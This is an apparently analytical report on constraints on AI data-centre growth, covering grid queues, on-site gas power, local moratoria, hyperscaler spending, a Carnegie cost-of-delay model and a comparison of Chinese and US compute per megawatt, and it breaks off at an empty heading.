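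PJM says it has processed more than 170 GW of requests to connect power plants since 2023 and planned to process another 30 GW in 2026. Processing these requests does not connect any data centre directly, but PJM will need the plants because it forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW of the increase.

In Texas, the queue of large consumers asking to connect to the grid grew from about 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW in January 2026. The record peak demand for the state's grid operator, ERCOT, is 85 GW. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the queue at the end of 2024. If that share still held in January 2026, they were requesting over 170 GW in Texas alone, well above JLL's figure of about 103 GW for live data-centre capacity worldwide.

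Developers will not build most of the capacity they request. A company that wants one campus may apply to several utilities and keep whichever offer comes first, and a land speculator may file a request to make a plot easier to sell. Both make sense when a place in the queue costs little. But engineers then spend time on projects that will never exist, and a utility that assumes the requests are all real may build lines and power plants for them. Queues are therefore a poor guide to future demand, though a long queue does delay the real projects.

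Reformers have mostly tried to make a place in the queue more expensive and harder to keep. Under Senate Bill 6, a Texas law of June 2025, developers of sites of 75 MW or more must pay a study fee of at least $100,000, show that they control the land, and disclose any similar request in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. The fee is trivial for a gigawatt campus, which costs $40 billion to $50 billion including its computers, so the disclosure rule probably matters more for serious companies. The queue was still growing in January 2026.

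Federal reform began in October 2025, when the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider standard connection rules for large loads. In its own plan the following January, PJM's board adopted a 50 MW threshold for large loads and third-party review of the demand forecasts that utilities submit (PJM, 2026). It also proposed a faster route for customers who bring new generation. The related express track for power plants would take up to ten large projects a year (FERC, 2026).

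On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates, which do not include ERCOT, to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads* explains that the orders concern, among other things, whether operators should set readiness requirements and deter speculative requests. The orders do not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. But commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

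The operators filed major proposals on 16 November. PJM's joint review of loads and power plants could reduce construction as well as save time. If a new plant and a data centre are no more than about two substations apart, much of the electricity can flow directly between them, and the wider network may need fewer upgrades than if engineers studied each project alone. FERC had already approved a study process of this kind for Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. Most other operators' changes were still proposals at the end of November, too recent to have shortened anyone's wait.

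### Generating electricity on site

Developers who can't wait for the grid can generate electricity at the data centre, either until they get a connection or permanently. Most American projects of this kind burn natural gas. A gas turbine burns gas mixed with compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft that drives a generator. Many developers choose aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines and start quickly. Others use reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a car engine does. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they are useful where limits on noise and air pollution are strict.

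AI sites need batteries because no gas generator can change its output fast enough to follow the swings in demand. An aeroderivative turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill and can then change its output by about half its capacity per minute. Batteries respond almost instantly, so they cover the difference while the turbines adjust. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of battery storage by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025.

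#### Reliability and overbuilding

Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A single gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance, so a site without a grid connection needs spare machines.

Take a site that needs 1 GW and uses 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. If the turbines fail independently, the numbers work out as follows:

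- With 10 turbines, all of them work at once only 60% of the time.
- With 15 turbines, at least ten work 99.995% of the time, leaving the site short for about 28 minutes a year.
- With 16 turbines, at least ten work more than 99.999% of the time, leaving it short for about 3 minutes.

The site therefore needs 1.6 GW of turbines to supply 1 GW. At 85% availability it would need about 21 turbines. Smaller turbines reduce the reserve needed, because each failure removes less power. With 50 MW turbines at 95% availability, 28 are enough, or 1.4 GW in total. Smaller turbines also cost more per kilowatt, about $2,500 against $2,000 in the IEA's assumptions, so the 1.4 GW fleet would cost slightly more than the 1.6 GW one ($3.5 billion against $3.2 billion).

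These results fit the IEA's estimate that developers must build 30–70% more on-site generation than the site demands. The calculation leaves out failures that hit every turbine at once, such as a break in the gas pipeline. Protecting against such failures requires stored fuel or separate backup generators.

#### Cost

An on-site gas turbine that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity uses about 8.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour. That gas costs 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) at the American price of around $4 per million Btu, and 10.2 cents at the 2025 European average of about $12. Most of the remaining cost of on-site power comes from the turbines, including spare ones that rarely run.

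| Source of electricity | Cost per kWh (IEA estimates) |
|---|---|
| Grid, large industrial users in the cheapest US states | about 6 cents |
| On-site gas, United States, turbines available 85% of the time | 18–22 cents |
| Grid, average industrial user in the European Union | 15 cents |
| On-site gas, Europe, as reliable as the local grid | 19–30 cents |

Better turbines lower the cost of on-site gas power in the US, but even at 95% availability it stays above typical industrial grid prices in much of the country. Developers pay the difference to open sooner. In Europe, the gas alone costs more than grid power does in Texas or Louisiana, which helps explain why nearly all on-site gas projects are American.

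#### Equipment and air permits

Turbines can take around five years to arrive, as long as the average American grid connection. The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 GW a year, and American buyers alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025. Only about 10% of those orders were identifiably for data centres' own power supply, so developers are competing mainly with utilities and other buyers. A company that reserved turbines early, or can rent them, may still get power sooner than it would from the grid, but one that orders today may not.

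In the US, a large gas plant also needs an air permit before construction starts if it would be a major source of pollution. The authorities have up to a year to decide once the application is complete. Developers may use pollution controls or fewer turbines to stay below the major-source threshold.

Colossus, the first data centre that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, Tennessee, used on-site generation to run AI chips before the grid could supply them. The site ran mainly on its own generation in 2024 and 2025, with more than 400 MW of gas turbines. County officials treated turbines on site for less than 364 days as temporary equipment that needed no permit, but environmental groups disputed this. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department permitted 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW. The company scaled back its on-site generation when it got a 150 MW grid connection,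 backed by 150 MW of batteries.

#### How much on-site power developers will build

About 5.6 GW of on-site gas generation for data centres is under construction worldwide, more than 70 GW is in development, and developers have proposed another 21 GW. Most of this capacity may take years to build or never be built. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 of the power plants, with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, construction had not started on 75% of that capacity, down from nearly 90% a year earlier, and the completed share had stayed at about 5%.

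The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation at data centres by 2030. Excluding spare turbines, this capacity would support 9–20 GW of demand and cover 6–13% of the growth in US data-centre capacity, so the great majority of new American sites would still depend on the grid. The share could be much higher among the largest AI campuses, whose owners have the most to gain from opening early.

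### Flexible connections

Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of the equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre with an ordinary, or firm, connection can draw its full allowance at any hour, so the utility must have enough capacity to supply it even during those peak hours. With a flexible, or non-firm, connection, the data centre agrees to cut its demand when the grid is short of capacity. The utility may then be able to connect it before finishing the grid upgrades that a firm connection would need.

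The site can cut its grid demand as agreed by postponing work such as AI training, moving computing to another region, or switching to batteries and generators. Batteries and generators keep the computers running while the site draws less power from the grid. A 1 GW site would need 4 gigawatt-hours of batteries to run through a four-hour cut without slowing down.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimated how much demand this could accommodate in 22 of the largest US grid areas. It added a constant new load to past hourly demand and calculated how often the total would exceed the highest past demand. If the new consumers cut their use by 0.25% over the year, the existing system could serve 76 GW of them. A cut of 1% would raise that to 126 GW. At a PUE of 1.3, 76 GW is enough for about 58 GW of IT power, more than Cushman & Wakefield's total for all live capacity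 in the Americas in mid-2026.

A cut of 0.25% is small, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. If a 1 GW site costs $45 billion and its owner writes that off over five years, 22 idle hours waste about $22 million of the $9 billion yearly cost. Most owners would gladly accept that loss to avoid waiting several years.

But the study measured spare capacity across whole grid areas and did not test whether the lines inside each area could carry power to the new sites. A campus in Northern Virginia cannot use spare capacity in Illinois if the lines between them are full. The 76 GW is therefore an upper estimate of what could connect quickly, and the true amount may be much lower where data centres cluster most tightly. The benefit also shrinks with each new site, because every extra gigawatt increases the number of hours in which the grid is short of power.

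Grid operators have started to offer such connections. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that FERC approved non-firm transmission service for large loads in SPP. In its June order, FERC also pressed PJM to consider similar services for customers willing to limit their use.

Forcing sites to be flexible has proved harder. PJM wanted to be able to cut supplies to large consumers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Voluntary deals are therefore the more promising route in PJM for now. They suit developers in a hurry better than cloud companies whose customers expect service around the clock.

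### Local refusals

A data centre with a grid connection and generators on order can still fail to get planning permission. Residents object to the noise, the land use and the effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 20 American projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, with a combined planned investment of $98 billion.

Loudoun County in Northern Virginia, which includes Ashburn, has more than 250 data centres, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). For years developers could build them there "by right", which meant that county staff approved any plans that met the zoning rules, without a political vote. In March 2025 the county's Board of Supervisors ended this and began requiring public hearings and its own approval for each project, as Schneider and Stolley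 (2025) explain. It exempted 23 data centres that were in development but not yet built.

In July 2026 the supervisors voted 6–1 to have staff study a pause on all applications until the county finished rewriting its zoning standards, expected in spring 2027. The county attorney warned that Virginia law permits such moratoria only in narrow circumstances, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). Staff were due to return with a proposal on 15 September, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). That month the supervisors also put off deciding whether to bring the 23 exempt projects under the new rules, because they feared lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

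Loudoun County's board approved the pause on 17 November. It lasts ten months according to Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, and twelve according to Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*. The pause also delays approvals for electrical substations, so it could delay power to sites that already have permission to build. The county attorney had advised that a pause probably could not cover projects that staff approve without a board vote, so those projects may go ahead. A court could still strike down the pause.

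Local opposition had already stopped individual projects. In October Amazon dropped its plan for data centres on a former university campus in Ashburn after a fight with residents and elected officials (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). In neighbouring Prince William County, supervisors voted 8–0 in July against a campus of nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*), and in September they voted unanimously to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). Across the state border in Maryland, Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium, and Venable lists similar or shorter pauses in Montgomery, Frederick and Baltimore counties.

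A developer refused in one county can try another, and about half of US live capacity is already outside the nine large city markets that Knight Frank lists. So far, local opposition has probably affected where data centres are built in the US more than how much capacity is built. It could start to limit the total if refusals spread to places with spare grid capacity, because a developer who moves has to start again with a new load request. The effect on live capacity will also take years to appear, because at the Americas' average wait of five years, a site that could not apply in Loudoun in early 2027 would have received power only in about 2032.

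## Why investment concentrates in the United States

About three-quarters of the data-centre capacity that opened worldwide in the first half of 2026 was in the Americas, even though large new sites there and in EMEA wait about twice as long for a grid connection as those in APAC. Grid delays therefore don't explain where companies build. The most likely explanation is that a few American companies have far more money to spend on AI than anyone else, and can find enough sites with quick grid connections at home to spend most of it there.

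Construction is just as concentrated in the Americas, which had about 80% of all capacity under construction at the end of 2025, according to Cushman & Wakefield. West Texas alone had 2.9 GW, more than all of EMEA. The firm reports that the Americas' total rose from 25.3 GW to 37.7 GW by mid-2026. Since another 6.9 GW opened in those six months, builders must have started roughly 19 GW. The same calculation for APAC, where the firm counts 4.8 GW under construction, gives about 2.5 GW of new starts.

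### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers (capital spending) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

| Company | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
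|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36 billion | $79 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $24 billion | $51 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $35 billion | about $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $19 billion | $35 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $114 billion | over $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Each 2025 figure is the 2026 figure divided by its growth rate, and Microsoft's quarterly figures are the total minus the other three.

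Late in 2025, Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion that year (Quartz) and Meta $70–72 billion (Newsday). Each forecast was 3.7 to 3.8 times the company's third-quarter spending. If the same ratio held for all four companies, they spent roughly $430 billion in 2025, and the 2026 total will be about 70% higher.

Some of this money does not go into AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for only $51 billion of its third-quarter spending. The totals also leave out some AI costs. Meta, for example, rents computing from cloud companies and records the cost as an operating expense.

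The totals also include spending outside the United States. Judging by Synergy's figures, the United States received about 59% of hyperscalers' recent capacity additions. If these four companies' spending is split the same way, around $300 billion of it will go to other countries in 2026.

American ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because the same companies dominated cloud computing in the early 2020s, when the US share of hyperscale capacity was falling by about a percentage point a year. They were spreading their data centres around the world because some customers needed fast responses and others had to keep data in their own country. For most AI uses, distance to the user matters little today, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. American companies therefore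 have less reason to build abroad to be near customers, and can put AI computing wherever they can get power soonest.

Being close to engineers probably matters even less, because the largest American campuses are in places such as Memphis, Abilene and New Carlisle, far from the Californian offices where many AI researchers work.

### Spending beyond operating cash flow

Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. Over the year to September 2026, the four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. This annual total fell by $88 billion between the second and third quarters, so another fall of that size would take it below zero. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's had already turned negative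 in the second quarter (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*).

Companies can cover a shortfall from savings, but they are also borrowing heavily. JLL counts $250 billion of AI-related bonds issued in the first half of 2026, $218 billion by companies with investment-grade credit ratings and $32 billion by riskier ones. The four companies' capital spending in those six months was about $305 billion. The bond and spending totals cover different groups of companies, but they suggest that bond buyers have become a major source of money for AI. JLL expects another $700 billion of long-term loans for data centres over 30 months.

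Companies can also get others to pay for the buildings. Fitzgerald reports that Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and outside investors would put up the other $33 billion or so. Meta will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments for technical equipment, energy and other supplies, and a further $152 billion of obligations that were mainly leases yet to begin. None of this counts as capital spending until Alphabet receives the assets, and some of it never will count.

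Morgan Stanley expects the world to spend $2.9 trillion on data centres through 2029, with hyperscalers paying for only about half from their own cash flow, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The American advantage so depends on access to credit as well as profits. Lenders charge a start-up with one product more interest than a company that could repay them from its advertising or software business if AI disappointed.

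### Investment in Europe and Asia

Spending in other regions is harder to total because the published figures cover different things. Data-centre investment in Asia-Pacific reached a record $11.6 billion in 2025, according to CBRE figures cited in The Real Deal's *Malaysia, Australia emerge as Asia-Pacific’s biggest data center growth hotspots* (2026). That total appears to cover deals in which investors buy data centres or the firms that run them, and to leave out chips and most of what companies build for themselves. Comparing it with the four American companies' spending, which averaged about $16 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026, would therefore be misleading.

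North American deal figures may be more comparable to the APAC figure. Data Center Frontier's *Hyperscale and AI Demand Push North American Data Centers Toward Industrial Scale* (2026) gives $92 billion, citing JLL's report on 2025. That is eight times the APAC figure, although JLL and CBRE may define investment differently.

France has announced €109 billion ($112 billion) in AI investment commitments, about half of what the four American companies spent worldwide in one quarter. Investors have yet to spend much of the money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site.

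Europe has ample capital. Its listed companies are worth about €16 trillion, and Norway's state investment fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. But no European company has a cloud business on the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's, so European savers who want to invest in AI often have to buy American shares and bonds.

### Leases signed before construction

Most of the capacity under construction in North America already has a user. JLL puts the total at 66 GW in mid-2026, with 95% committed, including 28 GW that companies are building for themselves. Cushman & Wakefield counts much less construction but reports a similar committed share for the Americas, 89% at the end of 2025. *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that many customers are now signing for space that will open in 2028.

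A signed lease helps a developer borrow, because the lender can rely on the tenant's rent. JLL finds that loans cost 2 to 3 percentage points more for projects with weaker tenants than for those with hyperscale tenants, or $20–30 million a year on a $1 billion loan. Hyperscalers make up 59% of tenant demand in North America, so many developers there can get the cheaper loans. Neoclouds, which mainly rent out AI chips, make up 11%, and AI companies 7%.

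Vacancy rates suggest that APAC and Europe lag for different reasons. About 1% of North American data-centre space is empty, against 10.3% of colocation space in APAC. Developers in APAC can get power sooner but have more trouble finding tenants. However, the APAC vacancy rate includes older halls that may not suit AI, and it fell slightly in early 2026 even as 1.4 GW of capacity opened. Polifke reports that Frankfurt has little space available and that customers reserve most of it before it opens, so the shortage there is of sites and power.

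### Speed at the quickest sites

Few American developers have to accept the average five-year wait. JLL finds that 77% of the capacity under construction in North America is in "frontier" markets such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana, up from 64% six months earlier.

Developers in EMEA could also move to Helsinki, Oslo or Madrid, where conditions are better than in the old hubs, according to Cushman & Wakefield's ranking. But Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin remain the most popular locations, even though they have the most severe grid and planning constraints.

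Some American projects have moved quickly. Texas regulators took 11 days to approve ten gas turbines at Stargate Abilene, and the first buildings opened 13 to 16 months after work began, depending on the estimate. Amazon had nearly 500 MW running at New Carlisle within 18 months. The data-centre company Colt opened a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land, but counting from the land purchase exaggerates the difference.

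### Carnegie's model of a 100 MW site

To estimate what such speed is worth, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, the model calculates the site's life-cycle value, which is the value today of all its future income minus its costs.

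The main assumptions are:

- **Owner:** a hyperscaler that pays from its own cash flow and discounts future money at about 6% a year after inflation.
- **Chips:** Nvidia GB200s, which the owner replaces every four years.
- **Income:** $10 per chip-hour at first, with chips in use 70% of the time. Prices fall as newer chips appear, and income is the same in every country.
- **Lifetime:** 12 years, plus a final sale value of eight times average yearly operating earnings.
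- **Power:** the average of two cases, one in which the site waits for the grid and one in which it runs on gas until the grid connection is ready.

Under these assumptions, the site earns nearly $200 million a month once it is full, which implies about 39,000 chips (39,000 × $10 × 70% × 730 hours). The American site has a life-cycle value of about $10 billion.

The time from project approval to the first running chips is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The model then gives the cost of various setbacks at the American site:

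| Change | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Immediate federal tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million |

Electricity prices matter less for data centres than for industries such as aluminium smelting. At the model's US price of 7.5 cents per kWh, electricity for a site drawing 100 MW all year would cost $66 million, under 3% of the site's initial yearly income. Construction wages and land prices also have a small effect, because 70–80% of the initial cost is computing equipment, which costs much the same everywhere.

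A six-month delay in opening costs $353 million, slightly more than state tax incentives are worth. These incentives may determine which American state gets a site, but other countries can match them. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday that could save a foreign-owned 100 MW site more than $500 million. The tax holiday is not included in the model because India had not yet put it into effect.

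In the default ranking, the UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany comes last. Another year's delay would drop the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. The default figures don't include the effects of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. A short war that delayed construction by six months and raised insurance and shipping costs would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States, and a prolonged war would put it sixth.

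### How two years and five years can both be true

Carnegie's 24 months is less than half of Cushman & Wakefield's average of five years for the Americas, mainly because the two counts start at different points. Cushman & Wakefield starts counting when a developer asks for power. Carnegie starts when the project has its main permits and a settled plan for getting power, which may be years later. Carnegie's figure is also an average of 30 months for grid-connected sites and 18 months for sites that start on their own gas generation.

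A single imaginary project could fit both figures:

- **January 2022:** the developer asks the utility for 100 MW.
- **July 2024:** the project has its permits and a plan for power, and construction starts.
- **January 2026:** the first chips run on gas turbines, 18 months after approval.
- **January 2027:** the grid connection opens, 30 months after approval and 60 months after the request.

Carnegie's figure also assumes a favourable location, such as Texas, and covers only the time until the first chips are running, about a year before the site is full.

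The American estimate has the best evidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that 20 sites in Epoch AI's database averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the database may over-represent unusually fast projects. They had fewer examples for other countries and were less confident in those estimates. Their 22-month estimate for the UAE is based largely on Stargate UAE, which is still under construction.

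### Weak points in the model

The cost of delay depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6%, delaying a $10 billion value by one year reduces its present value by $566 million, close to the model's $543 million. The model effectively assumes that a delayed site is the same business starting a year later. It leaves out customers lost to competitors, so the true cost could be higher for a company trying to release a new AI model before its rivals.

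The conclusion that a one-year delay costs more than doubling the electricity price also depends on chip rental prices. A 5% rise in income raises the life-cycle value by about 8.5%. If the same ratio holds when rental prices fall, an 11% drop in income would reduce the value to about $8.1 billion. A one-year delay would then cost about $440 million, the same as doubling the electricity price. The assumed rental price of $10 an hour is close to the lowest on-demand price in May 2026, $10.50, but large customers with long contracts usually pay less.

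In some countries, electricity prices may already matter more than construction delays. British industrial users pay about three times the American price. On the model's American figures, that difference would cost a site around $880 million, while the ten extra months needed to build in Britain would cost about $450 million. In Germany, by contrast, 18 extra months would cost $877 million, about twice the cost of paying the average EU industrial price of 15 cents per kWh. Speed is very important, but the claim by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "time swamps every other factor" is too strong.

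A larger problem is the assumption that income is the same in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this against the prices that Google and Amazon charge for an older generation of chips. Prices in most countries were within 10% of one another, and those in South Korea were 23% higher. This suggests that customers do not pay extra for American capacity, but prices don't measure how much capacity customers want in each place.

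Small differences in demand would change the ranking. About 2% more income for a US site would cancel the UAE's lead. Differences in income may also help explain why APAC's shorter waits have not attracted more building. The average wait to connect is 2.3 years shorter in APAC than in the Americas. Connecting that much sooner would be worth about 12% of a site's value, but a 7% shortfall in income would cancel that gain. Vacancy is 9 percentage points higher in APAC than in North America, though a new AI site with a hyperscale tenant would have a lower risk of standing empty than the average site.

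Finally, the model compares single sites, so it can't explain how many sites each country gets. Canada's returns are within a few percent of American ones, yet the United States has about 90% of live capacity in the Americas. A gap that large must come from how much money companies have available and how many large sites they can find. The UAE may be the best place for one more data centre, but all the Gulf states together generate less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States.

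### From early capacity to further building

Early capacity may also help a company build more. A company that opens a data centre sooner has more computing to sell and to use in developing its own AI models. Better models attract customers, whose payments help fund the next data centre. If this feedback is strong, a temporary lead could last for years.

Demand for cloud computing has been growing. Alphabet signed more cloud deals worth over $1 billion in 2025 than in the previous three years combined, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. By mid-2026, existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Amazon believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon and Alphabet both plan to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars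 that year.

The fall in free cash flow suggests that the cycle is not self-sustaining. Income is growing, but spending is growing faster, so the cycle now depends partly on lenders who expect future profits. Meta's Muse models, for example, are expensive to run, and the company expects them to become profitable only after large gains in efficiency.

Some of the demand comes from within the industry. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also major buyers of their computing capacity. JLL notes that AI companies lease capacity from hyperscalers, while neoclouds supply capacity to them. JLL sees this as a sign of scarcity, not risk, but it earns money from data-centre deals. If one large AI company cut its plans, several landlords and lenders could lose income at once.

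The law firm Foley surveyed the industry for its *2026 Data Center Development Report*, and 63% of respondents expected a market correction before 2030. Nearly four in ten thought the current pace of development was unsustainable. Foley itself does not expect a crash like the dot-com one, because the biggest investors are profitable and demand exceeds supply.

The feedback also favours American companies more directly than American locations. Amazon can spend its profits from Virginia on a site in Malaysia. Companies will keep investing in the United States only as long as they can find large sites there that open quickly, and there are signs that this is getting harder. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Investment explains the gap between regions better than grid delays do, but delays can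 still limit how fast even the richest companies build.

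## Why China's power supply yields a smaller share of AI compute

China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding supply quickly, but American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Electricity limits how much computing a country can run, but the amount it does run also depends on how many chips it can get and how much computing they do per megawatt. China is short of chips, and those at its best-documented AI site need about two and a half times as much power as Nvidia's latest to do the same computing.

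### Electricity supply and the move west

China added 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind power in 2025, both records, according to energy-administration figures quoted by the software firm NineTwoThree. These are maximum outputs. If the solar panels average 14% of their maximum and the wind turbines 25%, the new equipment will generate about 74 GW on average, or 650 TWh a year. That is more than the 485 TWh that all the world's data centres used in 2025, although some of the new power will come at times or in places where data centres cannot use it.

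Data centres used less than 1% of China's electricity in 2025. IDCA estimates that they draw 8.5 GW on average, or about 74 TWh a year, and the IEA's growth figures imply that the country used roughly 9,500 TWh in 2025. The equivalent share in the United States is about 5%. Even if IDCA has missed half of Chinese data centres' consumption, their share would still be under 2%.

Much of China's cheap power and spare land is in the west and north, far from the big eastern cities. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme that steers new data centres to hubs in places such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and hyperscale data centres a year after the launch. Western sites are well suited to training AI models because training does not require quick responses to distant users.

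Chinese officials count computing in exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a total of 788 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision in June 2025. An H100 performs 16-bit operations at half its 8-bit rate, so this equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The market-research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a separate Epoch AI estimate of 1.16 million for Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

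China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). If the target also refers to 16-bit precision, it equals about 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million in 2026 alone. The planned investment is less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend in 2026.

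### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives it about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. Dividing computing by power, and doing the same for Colossus 2 in Tennessee at the end of November 2026, gives:

- Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 MW = 476 H100-equivalents per MW.
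- Colossus 2: 1,475,000 ÷ 1,246 MW = 1,184 H100-equivalents per MW.

The difference comes from the chips. Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and about 8,000 older 910Bs. Its chips use an average of about 1.5 kW each, including their share of the power for servers and networking. Colossus 2 runs Nvidia's B200 and B300, which each have the computing power of about 2.5 H100s and use about 2.1 kW, measured the same way. An Nvidia chip at Colossus 2 therefore uses 1.4 times as much power as the average chip at Horinger but does about 3.5 times as much computing.

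To match Colossus 2's compute with Horinger's mix of chips, Huawei would need 3.1 GW of IT power and about 2 million chips. China could supply the electricity, but 2 million chips is more than Huawei's entire production for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, while the figures above give 5.5% because Epoch AI later raised its estimate for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August, gives 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still gave 946 MW on 6 November, when Horinger had 7.3% of Colossus 2's capacity. By the end of the month, that share had fallen to 5.5% because Colossus 2's figure had risen by a third and Horinger's next building had not yet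 opened. Computing capacity per megawatt at Colossus 2 hardly changed (1,175 H100-equivalents before and 1,184 after), so the choice of date does not affect the efficiency comparison.

Cottier and Bye also give 286 MW of IT power for Horinger, which is the capacity of four buildings, estimated from their cooling equipment. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks are in use, which lowers the figure to about 216 MW. One of the four buildings was not yet running in November, and the other three account for the 170 MW.

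The computing estimate for Horinger has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the power figure is right, the site has 210 to 830 H100-equivalents per MW, and even the upper end is well below the figure for Colossus 2. The Colossus 2 figure is more certain because the site's owner has disclosed how many chips it installed in the early phases.

Other Chinese sites do no better, judging by Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*:

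| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,184 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 MW | 407 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 MW | 269 |

In November, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Wuhu's computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents but left its estimate of electrical power largely unchanged. It made the cut because it had revised the mix of chips, which now includes about 84,000 Nvidia H20s. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with much less computing power than the H100, to comply with US export rules. Low computing capacity per megawatt can therefore reflect US restrictions as well as the quality of Chinese chips.

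### China's share of world AI computing

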